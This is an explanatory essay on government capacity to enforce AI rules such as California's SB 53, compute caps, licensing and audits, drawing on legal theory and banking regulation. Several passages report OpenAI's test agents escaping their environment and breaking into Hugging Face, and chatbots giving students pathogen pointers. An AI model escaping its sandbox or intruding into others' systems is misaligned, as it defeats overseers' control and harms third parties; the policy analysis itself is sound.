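# Government capacity to enforce complex AI rules

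## What does enforcing an AI rule require?

Regulatory capacity is what a government agency needs to make a rule work after a legislature has passed it. Several governments now have rules on artificial intelligence (AI) that require this capacity. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union has its AI Act, and the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips abroad.

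People who want AI regulated disagree about how much regulation a government can enforce. The doubters trust two blunt measures, a compute cap, which legally limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model or hold in one place, and export controls, which bar sellers from sending certain goods, such as AI chips, to certain countries or buyers without a licence. *Why I am skeptical of AI regulation as an x-risk mitigation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about AI and human extinction, argues that large technology companies break regulations and often carry on as before, and that the rules that do seem to work are mostly export controls on weapons, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. One reader replied that this difficulty is a reason to give regulation "teeth", meaning strong enforcement backed by audits or reliable monitoring. The essay *Radical Optionality* proposes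 holding off heavy regulation for now and building up the government's ability to regulate competently later.

### What an agency needs

An agency's capacity to enforce an AI rule has five parts. The first is expertise, meaning people who can read a safety evaluation and notice what is missing from it. The others are enough staff and money, information about the companies it oversees, legal powers to demand that information and punish breaches, and political backing to use those powers against firms with friends in government. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues that officials also need expertise well before any lawsuit, to choose priorities and turn them into workable policy.

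A government can have some of these parts and lack others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no named safety or evaluation institute with enforcement powers in any of them. Of 31 bodies specific to AI, only four had such powers, and one of those existed only in a bill. So in most of these jurisdictions, the people with the skill to test a model cannot penalise anyone based on the results.

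Enforcement fails when an agency does not know enough, has too few people or powers, or is not allowed or not willing to act. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026) reports all three problems in its Nigerian interviews, which describe laws that go unused because agencies lack technical knowledge, resources or will. The remedy depends on the problem, since hiring engineers does not help an agency whose minister will not let it sue.

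### One rule, step by step

SB 53's central duty, to publish a safety plan and follow it, shows where each part of capacity comes in.

Enforcing a rule first requires finding out whom it covers. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the duty falls on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that took in over $500 million, affiliates included, in the previous calendar year. The law does not require these companies to register. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a resulting circular problem in which an official needs a company's compute figures to show that the law covers it, but has no authority to demand those figures until coverage is shown. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal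 Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of frontier models as part of the legal groundwork governments need before they can generate and apply substantive rules. California officials will not overlook a company as well known as OpenAI, so the gap probably matters most for newcomers and for models that a company runs only in-house.

Whether a law applies also depends on the conduct involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models still in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

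Next, the official has to obtain information. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These reports leave out ordinary operations, so a regulator may learn of an accident but have little information about the months before it. When a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) based its account of the intrusion on press stories and the victim's interim technical report.

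Enforcing a rule also requires judging whether a company has broken it. OpenAI's safety plan called for special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had released a model in that class, GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rejected this reading, saying that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous". An official deciding who was right would have to interpret the company's own plan before examining the model.

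The attorney general has to prove a breach in a civil action, and an ambiguous plan helps the defendant. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Private parties cannot sue over non-compliance, so a case goes ahead only if the attorney general has the budget and the will to bring it.

Finally, the agency must defend its reading of the law, and sometimes the law itself, when it is challenged in a higher court. In the neighbouring field of misinformation law, for example, the Bombay High Court struck down India's official fact-checking unit in 2024, before the unit had begun to operate (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*).

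### Ranking rules by the judgement they demand

These steps are much easier for some rules than for others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators generally need more detailed knowledge when a rule is more prescriptive and the industry is more complex. Much of that knowledge is scattered across companies, and some of it has never been written down. The table ranks the main kinds of AI rule roughly by how hard they are to enforce.

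| Kind of rule | What the official must establish | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit, such as a compute cap or chip export control | How many chips or operations, where, and in whose hands | Little: mostly counting |
| Reporting duty | Whether the report arrived on time and was true | Little, until someone disputes a definition |
| Duty to publish and follow a risk plan | Whether the company did what its plan promised | Moderate |
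| Mandatory testing or outside audit | Whether the tests were the right ones and the results credible | High |
| Licence that depends on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the argument holds, before anything has gone wrong | Very high |
| Rules on particular uses, such as hiring | Whether a system treated people unlawfully in that setting | High, and needed again in each new case |

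Some reporting duties take more expertise to enforce than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the requirements that governments could place on AI companies into four kinds: notice before a large training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports of big data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A clerk can log a notice of a training run, but interpreting a test result takes a specialist. Even the simple kinds can be unclear in scope. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a European duty whose scope depends on one contested definition.

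The effect of a mandatory testing rule depends partly on the size of the agency that does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI could finish evaluations on time. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* warns that the federal government may not yet have the in-house capacity to evaluate frontier risks quickly enough.

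Regulators could license AI companies, as they do banks, or approve individual training runs, somewhat as they approve clinical trials. *The AI regulator's toolbox* lists both options. Either one reverses the effect of delay, because the developer must wait for approval before going ahead. An understaffed agency then holds up the industry, or gives in to pressure and approves applications without proper review.

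The last row is debatable, since courts have judged discrimination in hiring for decades, which makes the question more familiar than whether a model could help build a weapon. But there are far more employers than frontier developers, and what counts as unfair depends on the job, the applicants and how a manager uses the score. Counting chips doesn't help regulators judge any of this. *Mapping AI Policy* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) advises policymakers to identify as precisely as they can both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This is good advice for such rules, and the work they involve is largely the same.

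### Counting operations and judging safety

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments of its training text). A standard approximation puts the training compute at six operations per parameter per token: two to run the text through the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That gives

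6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An official can get the same figure from the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 6 × 10²⁵ in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. If the true utilisation were 30% or 50%, the total for those 17 days would be 4.5 or 7.5 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold of 10²⁶. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that later fine-tuning also counts towards that threshold. About twelve more days on the same chips would take the model over it.

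The calculation has to account for designs that use only part of their parameters for each token, and for chip speeds that depend on the number format. Still, two officials given the same accurate inputs will get nearly the same answer, and they can check the developer's figures against records of chip purchases or electricity use.

Now suppose the law also required this developer to have "adequately mitigated" catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk, in La Nación's summary, takes in foreseeable situations where a system could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, do over $1 billion of damage, give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks on its own, or escape human control. The official would have to decide:

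- which of these harms the model could plausibly contribute to, and how likely each is, when there may be no past cases to count;
- whether the developer's tests could have found a dangerous ability, given that a weak test and a harmless model produce the same clean result;
- how much the model adds to what a determined person could already do without it;
- what level of ability should have triggered safeguards in the first place;
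- whether those safeguards hold up against people who spend weeks trying to get round them, or against a thief who copies the model;
- whether to judge the company by what it knew on release day or by what came out later;
- how much remaining risk the public should accept in exchange for the benefits.

Several of these have no agreed measure. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose plan required mitigations only once a model had every ability needed for a given threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them. Similar models could therefore pass at one company and fail at another. The last item on the list is not a technical question, so engineering talent in the agency would not settle it.

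Calculating how much compute a model used is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, but can't replace that judgement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds but concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Finding out whether a particular model poses a risk requires evaluating it.

### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Developers hold most of the evidence on that list. Economists call this an information asymmetry because the company knows more about its product and conduct than the regulator does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but do not disclose much of this information. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models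 secure.

SB 53 makes use of the gap in expertise between companies and government more than it tries to close it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that trusts companies to devise their own risk practices, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. How well this works depends on the verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for disclosures to be available, shareable, legible and verifiable, and a published safety plan can easily be available and shareable without being verifiable.

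Other regulators routinely deal with secretive companies. Drug inspectors enter factories, tax officials read accounts, and antitrust lawyers subpoena commercial records. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), governments in those fields had already decided what firms must do, and therefore what the state was entitled to see, but they have not done so for AI. Access alone might not be enough either, since banks have gamed their supervisors' stress tests and AI firms may similarly be able to shape what they hand over. Public authorities also have less expertise than private firms, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a gap makes it harder to draft sound rules and enforce them day to day.

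### Powers on paper

Statutes are easier to use as a measure of enforcement capacity than staffing, because statutes are public and staffing is often obscure. The usual AI governance databases roughly take this approach, and *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* criticizes them for counting laws and strategies without showing whether any of them work. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score how ready national policies are for implementation, but they state that they grade what the documents provide and do not estimate enforcement success.

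The survey of misinformation laws allows a rough test of how far legal powers and government capacity diverge. Abbas and colleagues coded 409 laws, drafts and policies from 1995 to 2025 and scored each from 0 to 20 for the breadth and severity of its powers. The power to order a correction adds one point, removal of content two, fines three and imprisonment five, with further points for the range of subjects covered. The researchers compared the scores with the World Bank's rating of each country's government effectiveness. The correlation was −0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, so the scores account for less than 0.1% of the variation in government effectiveness.

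The result supports only the modest conclusion that a strong statute is not evidence of a capable enforcer. It does not show that legal powers are useless, and the researchers make no causal claim. The World Bank figure is a rating of a country's government as a whole, and the dataset has no structured record of the responsible agencies' staff, funding or technical skill. The team searched mostly in English and left out state and provincial laws. Evidence of enforcement came mainly from places that publish it, such as Singapore. The laws deal largely with speech and online platforms, and enforcing them is a different job from inspecting an AI developer.

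South Korea's record on sexual deepfakes, from the same survey, hints at how much enforcement capacity can matter. Over three years police made about 16 arrests from 793 reported cases. In the first nine months of 2024 they apprehended 387 suspects from 812 reports. Parliament toughened the law only in September of that year, so the new provisions can explain little of the jump. A dedicated police task force and a surge of public attention came at the same time, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Abbas and colleagues want the next edition of their data, due in mid-2027, to record enforcement units, staffing, funding and caseloads.

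## Why might governments be unable to enforce complex AI rules?

People who doubt that governments can enforce complex AI rules draw mostly on economics, legal theory and the history of other industries, because there are so few records of enforcement. They argue that officials know too little, that complexity makes rules unenforceable, that complex rules help companies capture their regulators, and that technology changes faster than governments can write rules.

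### Officials may know too little

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gives the broadest version of the argument that regulators know too little. His essay in *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford HAI collection on AI and democracy, covers inventions from the printing press to the internet. He argues that nobody foresaw their main effects on society, so no regulator could have prevented the bad ones in advance, and that free competition dealt with them better. In *Cochrane’s Law*, the blogger chandsooran summarizes his conclusion that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of its effects and downsides.

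Cochrane was arguing partly against another economist, Daron Acemoglu. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints a passage in which Acemoglu warns that disrupting complex social and economic relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Both men think the effects are hard to predict, which Cochrane takes as a reason to wait and Acemoglu as a reason to pay attention now.

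People who fear that AI could kill everyone often think governments act sensibly only where a clear, widely accepted standard separates good conduct from bad. Officials can tax a pollutant that anyone can measure, but they cannot choose between safety methods on which researchers disagree. Suppose a law forbids companies to release any model above a certain size until someone has comprehensively reviewed whether it might turn against people. The law is useful only if experts know how to carry out such a review. Otherwise, the company gets a meaningless certificate and the public is falsely reassured. Hiring more experts would not fix this, because nobody yet knows how to do the review.

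The best reply is that officials need much less knowledge than developers. Checking whether a system is safe may well be easier than building a safe one. An official who cannot tell can require the company to prove that its system is safe, and refuse approval if it doesn't. Officials also have few frontier developers to learn about, whereas financial regulators oversee thousands of firms.

If governments wait for experience, as Cochrane advises, someone has to collect it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, recommend adverse event reporting, a system for telling the government when an AI system has caused harm. They think it needs little technical or institutional capacity, and point out that US regulators of medicines and aviation already run similar systems. A reporting rule would supply much of the experience that Cochrane wants to see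 first.

This reply works less well for a disaster that no smaller accidents precede. A government cannot gain experience with such a disaster before it happens, and refusing every doubtful model amounts to a ban. People who expect that kind of disaster and distrust official judgement therefore tend to ask for a limit on compute.

### Complexity may defeat enforcement

A law can be complex because it takes a long time to write, is hard to apply, or tries to fit many different cases. Two older works of legal theory help distinguish these kinds of complexity.

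In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, as with a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. With a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, an official or judge decides what the law requires when reviewing what someone did. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and cost companies more to interpret.

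Whether a detailed rule or a general standard is cheaper depends on how often the law applies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule on model testing costs €20 million to work out and €100,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs €2 million to write and €2 million per case, because experts must argue over what was reasonable. After nine cases, the standard has cost €20 million in total and the rule €20.9 million. After ten, the standard has cost €22 million and the rule €21 million, and the rule remains cheaper from then on.

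On this reasoning, rules suit hiring software used by thousands of employers, while standards might suit a handful of frontier developers. Rapid change in the technology also favors standards, because a rule that needs rewriting after five cases never repays its cost. But the calculation assumes the agency can buy €2 million of expert work each time. An agency without experts might write a standard cheaply and then be unable to apply it.

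In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Colin Diver (1983) breaks precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the conduct its makers wanted. His example is a rule to keep dangerous pilots out of airline cockpits. A ban on flying after the sixtieth birthday is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy older pilots and lets a sick fifty-year-old fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk is congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. A long table of medical results and flying experience could be both transparent and congruent, but officials would find it laborious to use.

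A compute cap resembles Colin Diver's example of a rule that bars commercial pilots from flying after they turn sixty. Both rules are simple, but they can fit their policy goals poorly, a problem Diver describes as a lack of congruence. Sceptics of complex AI rules think weak agencies should accept that poor fit in return for a rule they can read and apply.

#### The evidence from banking

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that regulators facing an uncertain world should prefer a few robust rules to a detailed model of every risk. They give the example of a dog that catches a frisbee with one rule of thumb, running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

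Bank regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. A bank with €100 billion of assets and €4 billion of capital has a leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) of 4%. The international Basel rules instead give each asset a weight for its risk. If half of this bank's assets are government bonds weighted at zero and half are mortgages weighted at 50%, the weighted total is €25 billion and the risk-weighted ratio is 16%.

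The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, so a supervisor could do the calculation with pen and paper. The second, in 2004, was 347 pages long and encouraged banks to use their own risk models. The number of calculations for a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million. The number of British financial supervisors grew almost fortyfold from the late 1970s, yet Haldane and Madouros remark that no regulator predicted the 2008 crisis.

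They tested both ratios on about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later collapsed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but their leverage ratios did, with failed banks starting 1.2 percentage points lower on average. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the official Basel ratio.

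The result reversed for some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a statistically significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. The banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed them into riskier assets, and a leverage ratio does not measure that added risk. Alternatively, detailed risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure.

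A further test supports the view that complex models need a lot of data. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators that supervisors commonly use to random samples of the small banks, then used it to predict failures among the others. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single indicator, the share of a bank's assets held in cash and similar assets.

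AI regulators have no comparable sample of disasters, so they would have little evidence on which to base a detailed formula for scoring a model's risk. This supports the sceptics, but it also weakens the case for any particular simple rule. The 37 bank failures in the crisis showed which ratio was informative, while AI regulators have no similar record to show that compute is the right thing to measure. The banking tests also measured how well a ratio predicts failure, not how well it works once companies try to get round it.

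Haldane's simpler rules would still need skilled officials. He and Madouros write that such rules rely heavily on the judgement and experience of whoever applies them. In American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane*, he calls for bank examiners with more experience and discretion, rather than for more examiners.

#### What simple rules cost

The main reply to the argument against complex rules is that simple rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. A compute cap could block a very large weather-forecasting model while permitting a smaller one trained to break into computer networks. Guha and colleagues note that better algorithms let developers build, at minimal cost, small models that can beat large ones, so a cap would probably miss more harmful models over time. Banks similarly exploited the crude categories of the first Basel agreement during the 1990s, and the complexity that Haldane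 and Madouros criticise was partly a response to this.

Governments can also regulate complex conduct without writing a complex rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) compares three approaches. A government can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, which suits industries whose plants are similar. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, if inspectors can measure the result cheaply. Where companies differ and results are hard to measure, it can require each company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. Food regulators, for example, require factories to identify where contamination could enter and to monitor each of those points.

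SB 53 takes this approach to frontier AI. A company can change its plan as the technology changes, but the agency still has to tell a serious plan from an empty one. The company also has an incentive to write commitments that are almost impossible to violate, or whose wording it can dispute later, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the standard way to calculate whether enforcement deters anyone. A company that cares only about money compares what it gains from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it would gain €100 million and the fine is €450 million, the fine deters it only if

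probability × €450 million > €100 million,

so the chance that the agency catches and penalises it must exceed 100/450, or about 22%. Appeals make this harder. If the company pays after five years and can earn 10% a year on the money meanwhile, the fine costs it only about €280 million in today's money, and the required chance rises to 36%.

To penalise a company, an agency has to succeed at several steps in a row, and a rule that is hard to judge lowers the odds of success at each. The percentages here are invented to illustrate how quickly the overall odds fall.

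| Step | Compute cap | Duty to mitigate risk "adequately" |
|---|---|---|
| The agency learns the relevant facts | 80% | 50% |
| It concludes that the company broke the rule and brings a case | 90% | 60% |
| It wins, including on appeal | 90% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a penalty | 65% | 15% |

Under the cap, a company that breaks the rule can expect to lose about €290 million, so the breach does not pay. Under the other duty, it can expect to lose about €68 million, which is less than the €100 million it gains, so the rule fails to deter even though no single step in the right-hand column looks hopeless.

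A vague rule also makes the agency more likely to fine a company that did nothing wrong. This weakens deterrence, because the threat of a fine deters a company only to the extent that breaking the rule makes a fine more likely. If the fine is €450 million, and the chance of being fined is 5% for a compliant company and 15% for a guilty one, then breaking the rule raises the chance by only ten percentage points, which adds €45 million to the company's expected costs.

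Legislatures cap fines, which limits how far regulators can follow Becker's analysis and raise the fine when the chance of catching a violator is low. With a 15% chance, it would take a fine of about €670 million to cancel a €100 million gain. The EU AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose AI models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €15 billion can be fined at most €450 million. Under California's limit of $1 million per violation, a single fine could not cancel a $100 million gain even if the company were certain to pay it.

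The sum leaves out other things that companies fear, such as lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw a product. Vague rules can also make a cautious company do more than the law requires, because each extra precaution lowers its risk of losing a case. But a company with billions of dollars at stake in being first may decide to risk a fine.

### Companies may shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has little and so follows the issue less closely.

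Complex rules make it easier for large companies to turn regulation to their advantage. Few outsiders can follow a technical draft, so companies supply most of the comments. The regulating agency recruits people who have worked in the industry and may return to it. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over more sales than small ones can. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast with Cochrane, the host asks whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without protecting the largest existing companies.

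Guha and colleagues see the clearest danger in licensing, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed for AI to the US Senate in 2023. If only a few rich companies can meet the conditions for a licence, the scheme will keep out their competitors, intentionally or not. An industry can also take over the regulator's assessments, as happened under the second Basel agreement. Regulators let banks calculate their required capital with their own models and offered lower requirements to those that did, so the banks' commercial judgement replaced the regulator's own check.

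The best reply to this argument is that simple rules are open to capture too. A lobbyist can weaken a numerical limit just by getting the number changed. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* suggests that legislators probably added this figure to reassure start-ups and others worried about the bill's scope.

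Industry support for a rule is weak evidence of capture. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to it. According to *Radical Optionality*, the companies affected did not object to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The companies may have been shaping the rule in their favour or pointing out real mistakes, and an official needs independent expertise to know which. An agency that depends on companies for its facts is easier to capture than one with its own testers, so cutting capacity because of concerns about capture could make capture worse.

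### Technology may outrun the law

Technology can change faster than legislatures and agencies can revise the rules for it, which scholars of technology regulation call the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to settle how people could copy music at home. The spread of the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost immediately.

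AI may be a harder case because its progress has at times been exponential, and institutions have often misread such trends. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have run into a similar problem. It looked reasonable in the summer of 2024, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and other expenses, but the threshold would still have needed attention within months.

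This example counts against simple rules at least as much as complex ones, because a fixed number in a statute goes out of date faster than a duty to take reasonable care. The pacing problem therefore gives little support to people who want a compute cap because they distrust government, unless someone competent keeps revising the cap.

The usual reply is to write rules that are easy to change. A legislature can let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition. It can also pass if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an AI-enabled medical device, it has begun to approve some plans for future changes as well, so that the manufacturer can make limited updates without applying again. Guha and colleagues note that these plans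 do not cover using the device in a different setting or for a different group of patients.

Flexible rules, which agencies can revise, have their own drawbacks. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do, and that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can give them. Agencies also can't revise everything. The EU AI Act lets the European AI Office adjust which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the law itself attaches the duties to models rather than to companies. This has left developers unsure when a modified model becomes a new one with duties of its own. Flexible rules also require more continuing expertise than fixed ones, because agency staff must notice when a definition is out of date.

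### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues examine how these problems affect four common proposals for the United States. They ask whether each proposal is technically feasible, meaning that agreed engineering methods exist for doing what the rule requires, and institutionally feasible, meaning that the executive branch could develop the rule and carry it out. A government that lacks only institutional capacity can hire people or create an office, but it can't supply a missing engineering method that way.

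Disclosure rules require companies to publish information, some of which may be impossible to supply. These rules look like the cheapest of the four because an agency can ask for everything "relevant" and leave the company to gather it. But developers may not be able to predict a project's effects before it starts, and researchers do not agree on how to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Explaining every answer would also be prohibitively expensive for a system that gives millions a day.

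Even when AI companies can disclose what a rule requires, someone has to understand and use the information. Financial disclosure by American companies is supported by shareholders, who have money at stake and can sue over false statements, and by professional analysts, who turn dense reports into advice. AI disclosure has much less of this support. The evidence from finance is mixed. One study that Guha and colleagues cite found that common accounting rules brought benefits mainly where governments also strengthened enforcement, while another found that disclosure by hedge funds helped their sophisticated investors even without stronger enforcement.

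Registration requires companies to give information to the government rather than to the public. This could narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows, but the criteria for who must register may not correspond to risk. An agency could also face large numbers of registrations, companies that evade the requirement, and other agencies that claim the same jurisdiction.

Licensing demands the most of the agency, which must decide in advance what counts as safe enough. Safety officials can design a car crash test because they know how cars crash, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the ways people will use it. The agency would also have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new licence, watch for unlicensed models and be ready to withdraw licences. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter summary of the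 work, estimates that setting up the agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

Auditing AI is difficult because there are no agreed tests and applying them is expensive. In 2024, Guha and colleagues could not identify any federal agency with the position or resources to conduct AI audits. They consider private auditors under government oversight more promising, provided the auditors are independent of the companies they check.

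The four proposals overlap. If a government makes companies disclose their scores on particular tests, it has in effect created an audit. If it must review an audit before a company can release a model, it has created a licence. A legislature could therefore pass what looks like a light requirement and find that its agency needs the skills to enforce a stricter one.

Guha and colleagues also ask whether obeying a rule would reduce the harm. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots about pandemics for an hour and obtained the names of four possible pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that governments might do more good by inspecting laboratories that make DNA to order but don't belong to the industry's screening group. Their comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence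 of what newer models can do, but the case for inspecting laboratories doesn't depend on that comparison, since an attacker still needs someone to make the DNA.

Their analysis covers agencies that know too little or have too few staff and powers. They set aside political feasibility, so they do not test whether a capable agency would be allowed to act. They recommend incident reporting and supervised private audits, and advise against creating a single new AI agency because at least eight agencies already have some authority over AI.

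### What people conclude from this

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, favours few new rules. Under his preferred approach, "permissionless innovation", government enforces existing laws and helps industry develop voluntary standards. US federal policy has leaned the same way. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly barred interpreting it as authority for compulsory licensing.

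This position would leave more work to enforcers than to legislatures. Existing laws on negligence, fraud and discrimination are mostly standards in Kaplow's sense, so agencies and courts would have to work out what they mean for AI case by case. *Radical Optionality* adds that transformative AI would have military uses, and that even people who dislike the regulation of nuclear power do not want a free market in nuclear weapons.

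The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, wants governments to stop the development of such systems. In 2025 its researchers proposed an international agreement that would set a strict but simple limit on the scale of AI training and track the chips needed for it. The limit would also stop some harmless projects, but if the danger is as great as the researchers believe, that loss would be small by comparison.

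The agreement would need less expert judgement than a licensing system, but it would need far more political will and a way to verify what other countries were doing. *Radical Optionality* says such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future in the United States or Europe. A limit on scale also doesn't address better algorithms, so MIRI's proposal would prohibit some research too. Deciding which research is dangerous would require the kind of difficult judgement that a simple limit was meant to avoid.

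*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring frontier AI developers to follow high-level safety principles, closely oversee how they do so, and urgently build regulatory capacity. Regulators would make the rules more specific as they learned which practices work, rather than writing today's guesses into law.

The drawback of starting with broad principles is that they take the most judgement to enforce, and the agency would have to enforce them when it knows least. Until it caught up, companies would largely decide for themselves what the principles meant. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that if Congress passes only general principles, it leaves private companies and officials to settle the conflicts between those principles.

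In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build capacity before any heavy regulation, including through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for technical staff. They estimate that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost.

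Winter and Bullock address several objections, including that an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them and that a bad government could turn those powers against its opponents. They reply that elected bodies must supervise the agency, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because of these risks. Their approach is also more demanding than it first appears, because after reporting duties they would add audits of whether a company's safety policies are adequate, which is among the harder judgements in AI regulation.

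Winter and Bullock give no measurable trigger for ending the wait. They say that substantive rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to the public are appearing. Reasonable people could disagree about whether those conditions were met three months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government can also recruit experts in advance more easily than it can secure the political backing to use them.

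Agencies may also need to enforce rules in order to learn how. Staff who read reports and test models with a company's cooperation will learn a lot about AI, but not what evidence persuades a judge, how a company behaves when it has something to hide, or which words in a law fail when challenged. Kaplow's work gives a reason to expect this, since a standard gets its content as officials and courts apply it.

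The FDA's history offers some support. It approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and, as Guha and colleagues report, had approved 950 by August 2024, most of them in the preceding five years. By the time the number of applications jumped, the agency had been making these decisions for decades. Those devices were narrower than a general-purpose model and easier to judge, so AI regulators who want similar experience may need to start with modest binding duties and enforce them in real cases.

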